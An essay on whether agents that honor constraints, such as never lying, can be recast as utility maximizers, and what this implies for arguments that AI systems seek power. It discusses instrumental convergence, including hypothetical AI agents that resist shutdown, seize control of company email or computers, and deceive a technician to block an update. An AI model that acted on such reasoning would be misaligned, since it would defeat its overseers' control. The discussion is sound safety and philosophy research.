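# Turning non-promotional goals into utility functions over trajectories

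## Goals that are promoted, goals that are honored, and the argument about power

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means, such as staying in operation, keeping their goals intact, and acquiring resources. It is one of the main arguments in AI safety for expecting a capable system to seek power that nobody meant it to have. In this argument, a goal is an outcome the agent tries to bring about, but some goals don't seem to fit this description. For example, a person whose goal is to keep her promises won't usually break one today so that other people keep more of theirs next year.

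One view is that the argument about power applies even to an agent with a goal like hers, because anyone can redescribe her goal as a preference about outcomes, so long as "she broke a promise" counts as part of the outcome. Moral philosophers call this consequentializing, which means redescribing a theory or a pattern of choice as always picking the option whose outcome ranks highest. Critics mostly accept that the redescription works but doubt that it helps predict what the agent will do.

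### One lie against five

Suppose an agent answers questions for an office. It learns that if it tells one small lie this morning, five colleagues who would each have lied this afternoon will tell the truth instead. The choice has no other effects.

Suppose an agent can prevent five lies by telling one. If its goal is that people lie as little as possible, it tells the lie. If its goal is not to lie, it refuses, and five lies follow. It refuses because its goal doesn't concern the total number of lies, and it may even agree that more were told than necessary.

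In *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability*, Philip Pettit (2000) distinguishes promoting a pattern of behavior, which means acting so that there is more of it overall, from instantiating it in one's own conduct even if less of it results. He earlier called instantiating "honoring", which is a handier word. His example is two pacifists who value only non-violence. One honors it by refusing to fight, while the other tries to promote it by fighting a war to end all wars. Pettit notes that the two kinds of pacifist will often agree in practice. The Quakers and Bertrand Russell, for example, both opposed the First World War and disagreed only over the Second.

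Pettit is writing about what people ought to do, but the distinction also applies to what an agent is trying to do. A promotional goal favors whatever makes some outcome more likely or more complete. A non-promotional goal is to honor a value, keep a constraint or perform a particular act, even when doing otherwise would bring about more of the same thing.

If the five lies would be the agent's own, told later in the week, an agent that aims to lie as little as possible over its whole life should lie now. A stricter agent won't lie now, no matter how many of its own later lies that would prevent. Pettit mentions the stricter version in a note and sets it aside. The agent in the office example is strict in this way and refuses no matter who would tell the five lies.

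### Utility functions, policies, histories and states

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. When an agent can't be sure which outcome an act will lead to, it weights each number by the outcome's probability and picks the act with the highest average.

Suppose the agent that wants as little lying as possible scores each trajectory as minus the number of lies in it. If the morning lie is certain to work, lying scores −1 and refusing scores −5. If the lie works only with probability *p*, and all five colleagues lie anyway when it fails, lying leads to an average of 1 + 5(1 − *p*) lies. This agent lies whenever *p* is above 20%, because the average is then below five. The agent that will not lie refuses whatever the value of *p*, even when the lie is certain to work.

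A state is how the world is at one moment. A history, or trajectory, is a record of everything that happens from start to finish, and it may include the agent's own acts. A policy is a rule for what the agent does after each possible partial history.

The difference between states and histories matters for honoring a goal. Suppose the day ends with exactly one person in the office misled, either by the agent or by a colleague. A state-based utility function depends only on how the world is at given moments, so if no state along the way carries a trace of who misled her, it must assign the same utility to both possible days. A utility function over histories can assign them different utilities.

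In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) gives the standard argument for thinking an AI would have a utility function. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive around in circles, wasting time and energy without ending up better off by their own preferences. According to the expected utility theorem, as he presents it, an agent that is not open to losses of this kind behaves as if it maximizes expected utility for some utility function. This is called a coherence argument, meaning an argument that an agent whose choices fit no utility function does worse by its own preferences than it could. The conclusion is weak because it requires only that some utility function fit the agent's choices, and this causes much of the later trouble.

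### The instrumental convergence thesis

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He gave the example of a chess robot. The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so it will act to prevent that. More space, time, energy and matter would help it play, so it will try to get them, and it has no built-in concern for whoever had them before. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the off-switch argument to a single conditional.

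The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name and form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that attaining certain things would "increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many different final goals and in many situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. The reasoning for self-preservation is typical. An agent with a goal about the future can often make success more probable if it is still around then, so it has a reason now to stay around, whether or not it cares about its own survival.

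The argument about power assumes that goals are promoted, because it treats a thing as worth having when it raises the chance that the goal comes true. Omohundro's talk builds in the same assumption by defining an intelligent system as one that takes the actions "most likely to accomplish" its goal. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states explicitly that reasoning about convergent strategies generally relies on agents that choose acts for the futures those acts lead to, or at least behave as if they do.

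Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, states the assumption as a numbered premise. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if, and because, doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Together with the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal, this implies that almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire them. Sharadin accepts the premise about reasons but rejects the one about resources. He argues that, on the accounts of promotion philosophers have developed, whether acquiring such resources promotes a goal depends on what the goal is. For example, having a million dollars makes him no more likely to succeed in buying a stick of gum than having one dollar does. He concludes that instrumental convergence gives no cause for alarm about agents whose goals we know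 nothing about.

Bostrom had considered modest goals. He suggests that an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using extra resources to check and recheck that it made 32, if it has nothing better to do with them. One can side with either of them here, but the gum and the paperclips are both outcomes to bring about, so the disagreement is over how much power a promotional goal calls for.

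Sharadin's premise has different implications when the goal is not to lie. Control over the company's email would let the agent prevent thousands of lies. That gives an agent that wants as little lying as possible a reason to take control and to resist anyone who might switch it off. An agent that aims only not to lie itself has no such reason to take control, because it doesn't aim to reduce the number of lies in the world. Power could serve its goal only by making it more likely to refuse to lie, and it can already refuse. It also has no such reason to resist being switched off, since it would tell no lies while off.

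The contrast between promoted and honored goals is a bit overstated. An agent that only refrains from lying does nothing useful, so any system worth building will also have tasks to complete. Those tasks are promotional, and the thesis applies to them as usual, although the ban on lying rules out some of the means. The period the goal covers also matters. An agent that cares about not lying at any point in its existence has a reason to stop people from reprogramming it into a liar, which is Bostrom's point about keeping one's goals unchanged. It would not have that reason if it cared only about not lying now.

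### The objection, the reply and the counter-reply

The April 2025 LessWrong post *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue-driven AIs?* covers most of the dispute in one page of text and comments. It starts from the familiar worry that developers will try to build an AI that maximizes human flourishing and get one that maximizes something subtly different ("schmuman schmourishing"), which it can best do by taking over the world first. Now suppose they try to build a loyal friend and get a "schmoyal schmend". Why expect that the best way to be one is to take over the world? The objection is that an agent that embodies a trait or keeps a constraint has no outcome to promote, so the instrumental convergence thesis does not apply to it.

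One commenter answered that more power would make an AI more able to behave virtuously. If the virtue were treating others as equals, the AI could gain a lot of power and enforce equality on everyone. That answer treats a goal to be honored as a goal to be promoted. It is like telling the agent in the office to lie because honesty is so important to it. Another participant made roughly this point, saying that the AI is taking the virtuous action rather than optimizing for virtue. Someone replied by asking how anything takes virtuous actions without optimizing for taking them.

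Omohundro's talk contains a harder version of the worry. He says that a system given a kind of revulsion at modifying its own code will treat the revulsion as a problem to solve, perhaps by building proxy agents to make the changes for it. An agent with a distaste for lying might similarly get somebody else to lie for it. But Omohundro is picturing an agent with a promotional goal and a separate constraint that gets in the way of that goal. If the agent's goal is to keep the constraint, and the constraint covers deceiving people through others, the agent has no reason to get around it. It's unclear whether anyone can build such a system. According to Arbital, it probably isn't easy to remove outcome-seeking from an AI and keep the AI useful, because an AI that imitates a human planner, for instance, must represent planning somewhere inside itself.

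The objection is only that instrumental convergence gives no reason to expect agents with constraints to seek power. It does not imply that these agents are safe. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, a paper on AI systems that follow duty-based moralities, warns that such systems may carry distinctive risks.

The reply appears in the LessWrong comments as "anything that outputs decisions implies a utility function." A utility function can assign a low number to every history in which the agent lies and a high number to the rest. Refusing to lie now then maximizes utility, even if others tell five lies afterward. The agent is therefore promoting an outcome after all, a history in which it never lies. (The strict agent, which won't lie now even to prevent more lies of its own later, needs a slightly more careful function.) If the arguments about power apply to utility maximizers in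 general, they apply to this agent. The reply matters because theorems show that for most utility functions in some class, the best choice keeps more options open, and a recast goal might fall within that class.

Another commenter in the same thread replied that the one-liner is true only "in a boring sense" and that not every policy maximizes a non-constant utility function over states. For example, suppose an agent can stay in its room or cross to the other one, and it always crosses. If the left-hand room has higher utility, the agent would do best to stay there once it arrived, so always crossing is not optimal. The same is true if the right-hand room has higher utility. But always crossing does maximize a utility function over histories that gives the highest utility to the history in which the agent keeps crossing.

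The same trick works outside the rooms example. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), crediting the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, points out that any history of behavior is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a response to Shah, summarizes his argument that because all behavior maximizes some utility function, but not all behavior is goal-directed, maximizing some utility function doesn't make behavior goal-directed. The response calls this argument technically sound but holds that Shah overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals.

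### Whether a function fits, and whether it predicts

People in this dispute often misunderstand each other because "the agent has a utility function" can raise either of two questions. One is whether some utility function fits the agent's behavior. The other is whether knowing that such a function exists lets us predict what the agent will do next.

Some utility function over histories fits the agent that will not lie, provided that histories record who lied and when. This is a mathematical claim that no observation of the agent could count against, since some function over histories would fit whatever the agent did.

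A utility function that fits an agent's past behavior may not predict what the agent will do next. In 1916, the Quakers and Russell all opposed the war, and an observer could have written down a ranking of outcomes that fit everything they had done so far. She could not have used it to predict which of them would support the next war. Similarly, suppose the office agent has declined to lie twenty times. One function that fits ranks every history in which the agent lies below every history in which it doesn't. Another ranks histories by how few lies everyone tells in total, which fits because the agent has never met a case where lying would reduce that total. A third ranks highest the histories in which the agent refuses twenty times and then takes over the company's computers. All three fit the record, but they give different predictions for the twenty-first occasion.

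If she instead knows the agent's entire policy, she can predict what it will do from the policy alone. A utility function built to match the policy adds nothing to that prediction.

An observer can use some utility functions to predict what an agent will do. If she knows only that the agent minimizes the total number of lies, she can work out that it will tell one lie for a 25% chance of preventing five others, but not for a 15% chance, even if she has never seen it face such a choice. To do this she has to know more than that some function fits the agent's behavior; she has to know which function it is, or at least have narrowed down the candidates. So a defender of the thesis who recasts an agent that will not lie as a utility maximizer still has to give a reason to think the histories it ranks highest are ones in which it holds power.

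## How a moral constraint becomes a ranking of outcomes

Recasting an agent that keeps a constraint as a utility maximizer requires writing down a utility function. Moral philosophers worked out how to do this in their debate over consequentializing. Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, gave a method that is still the usual starting point, which is to count whatever features of an act the theory treats as relevant among the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, then a broken promise is a bad consequence. How bad it is has to be decided separately, and this is hard when risk is involved. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that any plausible theory can be recast this way.

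### From verdicts to a ranking

The construction starts with the theory's verdicts about which acts are permitted and which are forbidden in each choice someone might face. If one lie in the office this morning would keep five colleagues from lying this afternoon, a theory that forbids lying still permits only refusing to lie.

The next step is to widen what counts as an outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, it is now standard to count everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act, including the act itself. Utilitarians tend to count only what the act causes, and by that standard the morning lie has excellent results. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, takes the outcome to be an entire possible world, so choosing between acts is in effect choosing between worlds. For the office example, histories that include the agent's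 own acts are enough.

The next step is to rank the outcomes in each choice, with the outcome of every permitted act above that of every forbidden one. If the theory treats some permitted acts as better than others, the outcomes of the better acts rank higher. An agent that always picks an act with a top-ranked outcome then does what the theory permits.

A ranking of outcomes that captures a moral constraint has to take into account who performs an act, as well as whether it is performed. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own. Under common-sense morality, he shouldn't. But if a broken promise is simply a bad thing for a history to contain, two are worse than one, and Abe should break his. Abe's ranking therefore has to differ from a bystander's. Abe puts the history in which he keeps his promise on top, while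 the bystander has no reason to. The encyclopedia cites the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who was working on such rankings in the early 1980s, and suggests justifying them by Abe's special responsibility for his own promises, which he doesn't have for Bert's and Carl's.

This is why Dreier thinks the important division is between agent-neutral theories, which give everyone the same aims, and agent-centered theories, which don't. He thinks philosophers have been arguing about the wrong contrast, between theories that are about consequences and theories that aren't. In *Relativity of Value and the Consequentialist Umbrella*, Louise (2004) asks a related question, whether non-consequentialist theories differ by having values that vary from agent to agent or by having agents honor values instead of promoting them. The recipe replaces honoring a value with promoting one that varies from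 agent to agent. For example, an agent that honors honesty becomes an agent that promotes a history in which it doesn't itself lie.

### Three ways to score honesty

"A history in which it doesn't lie" is still ambiguous, and different readings give different agents. Here are three utility functions, where *h* is a history and *t* is a time:

- U1(*h*) = −(the number of lies anyone tells in *h*)
- U2(*h*) = −(the number of lies the agent tells in *h*)
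- U3(*h*, *t*) = −(the number of lies the agent tells at time *t* in *h*)

Case A is the office example, in which one lie now prevents five lies by other people. In case B, one lie now prevents five of the agent's own later lies. Say a technician plans to install an update at noon that will make the agent lie five times in the afternoon, and the agent can get him to cancel it by telling him something false. (The case needs something like the update. An agent that refuses to lie on every occasion has no later lies to prevent, unless something other than its present goal is going to produce them.)

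| | Score if it lies now | Score if it refuses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, U1 | −1 | −5 | lie |
| Case A, U2 | −1 | 0 | refuse |
| Case A, U3 for now | −1 | 0 | refuse |
| Case B, U1 | −1 | −5 | lie |
| Case B, U2 | −1 | −5 | lie |
| Case B, U3 for now | −1 | 0 | refuse |

U1 describes a promotional goal. The philosopher Robert Nozick called the same structure applied to rights a "utilitarianism of rights", and Brown repeats his objection that someone with this goal should kill one innocent person if that stops somebody else from killing two. U2 gets case A right, which is enough for many philosophical purposes. Portmore's *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions* defines an agent-centered restriction as a ban on acts of some type that holds even when breaking it would stop two or more *others* from doing comparable things, and U2 meets that definition. But an agent with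 U2 still treats its own honesty as a quantity to maximize, so it deceives the technician so that it can be honest later.

U3 stops that, but it is a family of functions, one for each time, rather than a single function. At nine o'clock the agent maximizes U3 for nine o'clock, at three it maximizes U3 for three, and these rank histories differently. At nine it is indifferent to what it says at three. Even if it could get the update cancelled with a polite and truthful request, U3 for nine o'clock would give it no reason to ask. It might also agree this morning to read out a false press release tomorrow, because agreeing isn't a lie if it sincerely expects to do it, and then refuse tomorrow.

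A single function can have roughly the same effect if it penalizes lies less the later they come. Suppose the agent could tell at most *n* lies in any one period, the penalty for a lie now is 1, and the penalty is multiplied by *r* with each later period. The total penalty for all later lies is then at most *n*(*r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …) = *nr*/(1 − *r*), which is less than 1 as long as *r* is below 1/(*n* + 1). With at most five lies per period, *r* has to be below one sixth. If *r* is one tenth, the total penalty for all later lies is at most 5/9, or about 0.56, so the agent refuses in case B and in every case like it.

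An agent with this function cares about its later lies, so unlike the agent with U3, it would make the polite request. It is also slightly less strict. Five lies in the next period lower its utility by 0.5, so it would accept a 40% chance of lying now to avoid them. I think whether that makes it a better or worse model of an honest agent depends on what one wants from honesty.

### Whether the rankings fit together

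The ranking step handles one choice at a time. A utility function has to handle all of them together, because each history gets one number and keeps it from one choice to the next. Brown works out exactly when this is possible. He counts a theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds, shared by everyone, such that the permitted options in every choice are the ones that rank highest. He then proves that a theory has this form if and only if it meets three conditions:

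- Agent neutrality: two people choosing among the same worlds have the same permitted options.
- No moral dilemmas: every choice includes at least one permitted option.
- Dominance: if *x* is right and *y* is wrong in one choice, then *y* is wrong in every choice where *x* is also available.

The proof builds the ranking from pairs. One world ranks at least as high as another if it would be right to choose it when those two were the only options. Since there are no dilemmas, at least one of the two is always right, so every pair can be ranked. The rankings also can't form a circle. If *x* beat *y*, *y* beat *z* and *z* beat *x*, then by dominance each would be wrong in a choice among all three, and that choice would be a dilemma. Agent neutrality makes the ranking the same for everyone.

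U2 fails agent neutrality. If each of us has the goal of not lying, and the options are a world in which you lie and I don't and a world in which I lie and you don't, I should pick the first and you should pick the second. Brown considers ranking pairs of a world and a person instead of worlds, so that the same world can rank differently from my position and from yours. Then U2 fits, but so do many other rankings, because no choice depends on how a pair centered on me compares with a pair centered on you. He concludes that agent-centered theories don't tell everyone to maximize a single thing, the good.

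This is a problem for a philosopher who wants there to be such a thing as the good, but not much of one for someone who wants to describe a single AI. The function only has to rank histories for that AI, and it doesn't have to be the only function that would work.

It matters how the function picks out the agent. Suppose an office runs two copies of an agent, unit 7 and unit 8, and gives both a function that counts lies by unit 7. Unit 8 will then lie whenever doing so prevents unit 7 from lying. For both units to refuse, the function has to count "my lies", where "my" refers to whichever unit is applying the function. Howard builds a theory on this in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*. He argues that moral theories of every type incorporate constraints by assessing states of affairs in a first-personal way, and that constraints are therefore logically consistent with value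 that is the same for everyone. He names Brown among those he disagrees with.

Brown's model doesn't include time, but U3 fails a version of agent neutrality that applies to times instead of agents. The agent at nine and the agent at three rank the same two histories differently, just as you and I did. This disagreement is harder to dismiss than ours because the same AI exists at both times and is supposed to have a single utility function.

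Moral dilemmas cause a different problem. Suppose the agent must never lie and must never reveal a client's secret. Somebody asks whether the client is about to sell the company, and keeping quiet would give the answer away. Every option is forbidden, but among finitely many options one always has the highest-ranked outcome, so the recipe permits it. Brown thinks letting some outcomes be incomparable wouldn't help, because an option that no other option beats is one of the best, and consequentialists can't call one of the best options wrong.

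Other philosophers are less worried. Dreier defends the claim that each *plausible* moral view has a consequentialist equivalent, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia he handles dilemmas by denying that views containing them are plausible. Martin Peterson would allow a circular ranking, in which each option ranks below another and so every option is wrong. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* lists both, along with Portmore, on the opposite side from Brown.

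A utility function can't represent Peterson's suggestion, because numbers can't be ordered in a cycle. But an agent in a dilemma still does something, even if it only stands there silently and so gives the secret away. *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen 1997) calls this "decisional inescapability": people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging. A utility function can describe what the agent ends up doing, but not that the action violated the agent's own standards.

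### When the menu matters

Ordinary patterns of choice can violate Dominance. Brown's example is a made-up theory that permits an option if it yields at least 80% as much well-being as the best one available. Suppose three options yield 100, 80 and 120. The cutoff is 96, so the option that yields 100 is permitted and the one that yields 80 is forbidden. If an option that yields 60 replaces the one that yields 120, the cutoff drops to 80. The option that yields 80 is then permitted, even though the option that yields 100 is available in both cases.

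The same thing can happen with honesty. Imagine an agent that likes to be candid but follows a rule of tact that forbids the bluntest answer available. Given a choice between a vague answer and a plain one, it gives the vague one, but if a brutal answer is also available, it gives the plain one. We can't assign one number to "vague" and another to "plain" in a way that fits both choices.

Sen gives a general reason not to dismiss such an agent as confused. Preferences can depend on how a choice is made, including who makes it, and he thinks a suitably formulated account of maximizing can accommodate that, though he adds that the regularities standard models assume will need significant changes.

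One way to accommodate the tactful agent is to define outcomes more finely, so that the history includes which answers were available. "A plain answer when a brutal one was available" and "a plain answer when it was the bluntest available" are then different outcomes with different numbers, and the agent maximizes after all. Dominance can no longer fail, because no outcome appears on two menus, but for the same reason it rules nothing out. The agent will never choose between those two plain answers, since a brutal answer can't be both available and unavailable, so its choices can't reveal which it ranks higher. Brown rejects this move because, as he argued before, too many rankings fit. He also concedes that agent neutrality similarly rules nothing out if the worlds I could really bring about never overlap with the worlds you could bring about.

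Some of Brown's counterexamples are a weaker objection to utility functions than to moral theories, because a theory can permit several acts, whereas an agent performs just one. Theodore Sider proposed self-other utilitarianism to let people make sacrifices. It permits an act if the act is best for everyone in total, or best for everyone other than the agent. Suppose the agent and one other person can get (1, 1), (0, 1) or (1, 0), with the agent's well-being first. The theory permits (1, 1) and (0, 1) and forbids (1, 0). If (1, 1) is removed, it permits both of the others, which violates dominance. But an agent that picks (1, 1) from the three and (1, 0) from the two complies with the theory both times, and an ordinary ranking fits its choices. Only some ways of using the theory's permissions cause a problem, such as picking (0, 1) from the three and (1, 0) from the two.

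### Finite and infinite penalties

So far the agent has always known what each act would lead to. Brown assumes this for simplicity, and in that case an ordering of outcomes is enough. An agent facing risk needs numbers that measure how much better one outcome is than another, because it has to weigh a small chance of a bad outcome against a large chance of a mildly good one. Some philosophers use the recipe to handle risk. Seth Lazar, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, recasts his duty-based theory because doing so "makes deontological decision theory possible." He starts from what the theory requires when the facts are known and uses decision theory to work out what it requires when they aren't.

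The size of the penalty is hard to choose. Suppose the office agent also writes reports. Each report adds 1 to its utility, and each of its own lies subtracts *K* = 1,000. It will then tell a lie that gets 1,001 more reports written. It will also tell a lie that has a one-in-five chance of getting 6,000 more written, because the expected gain is 1,200. It lies whenever the expected gain is more than *K*. A bigger *K* makes this rarer, but if there is no limit to how much good a lie could do, no finite *K* rules out lying.

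In practice, the possible gains from lying may be limited. If the agent can write at most 900 reports in its lifetime, a penalty of 1,000 means it never knowingly lies for the sake of reports. That is a decent answer to the worry about huge gains, and I don't see why a designer would need more than that for lies that are certain. But it doesn't help with case B, where the gain is in lies avoided, because a bigger penalty raises both sides of the comparison.

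Dreier himself suggests treating an absolute ban as a penalty that takes priority over everything else, so that no amount of other good makes up for it. This violates continuity, one of the axioms behind the expected utility theorem. Suppose the agent prefers working honestly to doing nothing, and prefers doing nothing to a history in which it lies. Continuity requires some gamble between honest work and lying that is exactly as good as doing nothing. No such gamble exists if lying is infinitely bad, because any chance of a lie makes the gamble worse than doing nothing, and with no chance of a lie it is better. So no function that assigns ordinary numbers to histories can represent these preferences by expected value.

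Assigning a lie a utility of −∞ makes things worse, because every option with any chance of a lie then has an expected utility of −∞, and the agent is indifferent between a one-in-a-million chance of lying and a near certainty. A better method is to rank options by their chance of lying, lowest first, and use the expected number of reports only to break exact ties. An agent that chooses this way ranks its options consistently, but it doesn't maximize expected utility in the usual sense, so a theorem about agents that do would not automatically apply to it.

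It also wouldn't get much work done. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that almost any act has some chance of falling under almost any interesting description. Whatever you do today might break a promise you made years ago and forgot. If any chance of a violation is enough to forbid an act, an absolute ban on breaking promises forbids everything. The agent with two scores has a similar problem if its goal is U2, since staying switched on for another hour carries some chance of a malfunction that makes it lie. Exact ties almost never happen, so the reports almost never affect its choice. If the ban instead applied only when a violation was certain, Huemer says, it would almost never apply.

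U3 does better here because an agent deciding what to say now usually knows whether it believes what it is about to say, so the chance that it is lying is close to 0 or 1. Huemer discusses a similar solution for the doctrine of double effect, which forbids intentionally harming innocent people but sometimes allows harm that one merely foresees. A pilot may not know whether his bombs will kill civilians, but perhaps he can be certain that he doesn't intend them to.

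Huemer doesn't think this works. He cites a doubt from Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, about whether people can be absolutely certain of their own intentions. He gives more weight to the objection that if the doctrine allows intentional harm to people who aren't innocent, the agent has to judge whether its target is innocent, which brings back the uncertainty. A ban on lying would have the same problem if it made an exception for people who have agreed to be fooled, such as the other players in a bluffing game, because the agent may know that it is bluffing without being sure that the other person is playing.

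### A limit on the probability

The obvious compromise is a threshold of, say, 5%. If the chance of a violation is above that, the agent must not act, whatever the gain, but if it's below, a large enough gain can justify the act. Courts do something like this when they convict people on less than complete certainty.

In Smith and Jackson's example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. He may be doing it on purpose or he may be innocent. If the chance that he is innocent is 4%, which is under the limit, shooting him is permissible. A second skier on another slope threatens another ten people, and he also has a 4% chance of being innocent, independently of the first. Shooting him is permissible too. But the chance that at least one of the two is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, which is over the limit. So shooting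 each skier is permissible, whether or not the other is shot, but shooting both is impermissible.

Huemer calls the principle this violates "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". He also gives a mirror-image case involving duties to bring something about. Suppose that producing an artistic masterpiece takes priority over any amount of poverty relief, provided the chance of success is above the threshold. You have $20,000, and two artists each need $10,000 and have slightly less than the threshold chance of producing a masterpiece. Funding only one is a mistake, since the poor should get the money, but funding both is right, because their combined chance of producing a masterpiece is above the threshold.

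The office agent might have to decide whether to send two notices, each with a 4% chance of misleading its reader. It sends both if it treats them as two acts, but neither if one command sends them together. The chance that at least one notice has misled somebody is slightly over 50% after 17 such notices and about 98% after 100. Huemer similarly argues that any criminal court system that convicts on less than certainty will almost surely punish some innocent people eventually, and that whoever sets it up knows this.

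The agent could treat the 5% as a budget for its entire existence. One notice at 4% then leaves roughly one percentage point of risk, and once that is used up, the agent has to stop sending anything doubtful. This removes the inconsistency, but an agent that has been running for a week would have to refuse things that a newly started copy would do.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2019), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend the threshold differently, arguing that constraints protect individual people and that a pair of people isn't an additional person with rights. Each skier has a claim against being shot if the chance that he is innocent is too high. That chance is low enough for both skiers, so nobody has a complaint about the joint act, and no one person faces the 7.84% risk. This seems right for two skiers, or for two notices that go to different people. The argument's implications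 are less clear when both notices go to the same colleague, who then faces a 7.84% chance of being misled at least once.

Risk thresholds don't fit easily into a utility function. With a finite penalty of *K*, the agent accepts a chance *p* of a violation whenever the gain is more than *pK*. If *K* is 1,000, it accepts a 5% risk for a gain above 50, and a 50% risk for a gain above 500. The highest risk it accepts depends on the gain, and no choice of *K* fixes it at 5%. A fixed limit requires histories that include the agent's own probability estimates, so that the function can penalize acting on a risk above 5%, whether or not anybody was misled. If the possible gains are bounded, a finite penalty is then enough. But someone still has to decide whether two notices sent by one command are one act at 7.84% or two acts at 4% each, and a utility function can represent either answer.

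## What the recasting shows about a moral theory

Suppose the recipe works for some moral theory, so that an act's outcome ranks highest exactly when the theory permits the act. Someone who holds the theory because she thinks people have a right to the truth is then told that she has been ranking outcomes all along. Philosophers disagree about whether she has learned anything about her own view.

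### The charge of gimmickry

One response is that the ranking is a gimmick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) for this complaint, and Peter Vallentyne used the word in the title of a 1988 paper, "Gimmicky Representations of Moral Theories". The complaint is easiest to see with a theory that has nothing to do with outcomes, such as theological voluntarism, which holds that acts are right when they accord with God's will. Suppose God wills that we keep the Ten Commandments. The recast version ranks one outcome above another if the agent keeps the commandments in the first and breaks one in the second. Nobody would have thought of this ranking without already knowing the commandments, and it omits the theory's reason for obeying them, which is that God wills it.

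The same trick can also recast a theory as a form of Kantianism. On one reading, Kantianism holds that an act is right if it shows proper respect for humanity. To "Kantianize" utilitarianism, we only need to add that an act shows proper respect if and only if it produces the most pleasure, net of pain. So if recasting proved that everyone is really a consequentialist, it would also prove that everyone is really a Kantian.

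Some philosophers can accept all this because they recast theories only for convenience. Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele recast duty-based and virtue-based ethics to fit them into decision theory. As quoted in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, they admit that their models "either misrepresent or make opaque" the justifications that agents who follow these theories would give. The criticism matters more for Dreier and Portmore, who both claim that we learn something about morality from recasting.

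### Dreier: the same view in another notation

Dreier holds in *In Defense of Consequentializing* (2011) that only a moral view's verdicts matter, so two theories that agree about every act are the same view written in two notations, much as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature.

Dreier's example is John Rawls, who held that equality in an outcome helps make an act right without making the outcome good. Suppose you agree with Rawls, while Dreier says that equality is a good feature of outcomes and therefore helps make acts right. Dreier thinks the two of you would soon notice that you disagree only about how to use the word "good". On this view, the recast theory is a gimmick only in the sense that it restates the original theory in different terms, much as a Celsius temperature can be restated in Fahrenheit.

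The example is persuasive, but the general claim needs more support. Dreier, following Philippa Foot, suspects that our idea of a good outcome has too little content to be separate from our idea of what to choose. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* answers that for many deontologists, who believe in duties that limit how we may pursue good results, an outcome's goodness is only one of the things that make it worth choosing. Nozick described a theory that tells us to maximize the happiness of all living beings but never to sacrifice a human being for others' benefit. Happiness comes in amounts, and one creature's gain can make up for another's loss. The ban is based on human beings being rational and separate from one another, not on an amount of anything. Someone who holds this theory therefore has a decent reason to call only the happiness "good" and to say that a worse outcome is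 sometimes the right one to choose.

Treating "has the highest-ranked outcome" and "ought to be done" as meaning the same thing is also a problem. In a case the Stanford Encyclopedia borrows from Frank Jackson, wonderful things will happen if you raise both arms, dreadful things will happen if you raise only the left, and things will be OK if you raise neither. You are free to raise both, but you know that if you raise the left, you won't raise the right. Some philosophers say you shouldn't raise your left arm, because dreadful things will follow, while others say you should, because it is part of the best thing you could do. Both groups rank the outcomes the same way but disagree about what you ought to do.

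### Portmore: a better theory than the original

In *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011), Portmore thinks reasons matter as well as verdicts, so he can't use Dreier's defense. He says the recast theory is different from the original and more attractive. Utilitarianism permits killing an innocent person to make the world slightly happier, but even people who reject it often find it appealing. The usual explanation is that bringing about the best outcome seems like it could never be wrong, which philosophers in this debate call the Compelling Idea. Portmore wants to keep something like this idea and still forbid the killing.

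*Consequentializing and Its Consequences* points out that the two defenses conflict. If Dreier is right that "good" just means "worth choosing", then the Compelling Idea means only that we may do what is worth choosing, which is no reason to prefer consequentialism to any other theory. And if a theory and its recast version are the same theory, one can't be more compelling than the other.

Portmore also has to explain what the recast ranking measures. When Abe keeps his promise and so lets Bert and Carl break theirs, the outcome isn't better overall. It may not be better for Abe either, if keeping the promise leaves him much worse off. The recast theory has to say that it is better *relative to* Abe. Mark Schroeder said in 2007 that he understands "good" and "good for", but objected, "I do not understand what 'good-relative-to' talk is all about" (quoted in Hurley, *Consequentializing and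 Deontologizing*, 2013). He therefore can't see the appeal of avoiding what is worse relative to oneself.

Portmore avoids this by ranking outcomes by what the agent ought to prefer, an idea that is much easier to understand. If Sergio can rescue only one of two groups of drowning people, a mother ought to prefer that he rescue the group with her child in it, even if the other group is somewhat larger. She can think this and also think that Sergio ought to save the larger group.

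This makes the ranking intelligible, but it may make the theory less appealing. "Do whatever is best" is hard to argue with partly because everyone can share that aim, and Abe and Bert don't share an aim if each should care most about his own promises. Benjamin Sachs raised another difficulty in 2010. Once a consequentialist has a ranking on which Abe should prefer to keep his promise, a deontologist can accept the same ranking and agree that Abe may always bring about the outcome he should prefer. To claim an advantage, Portmore has to add that Abe's act is right *because* of his reasons for preferring its outcome.

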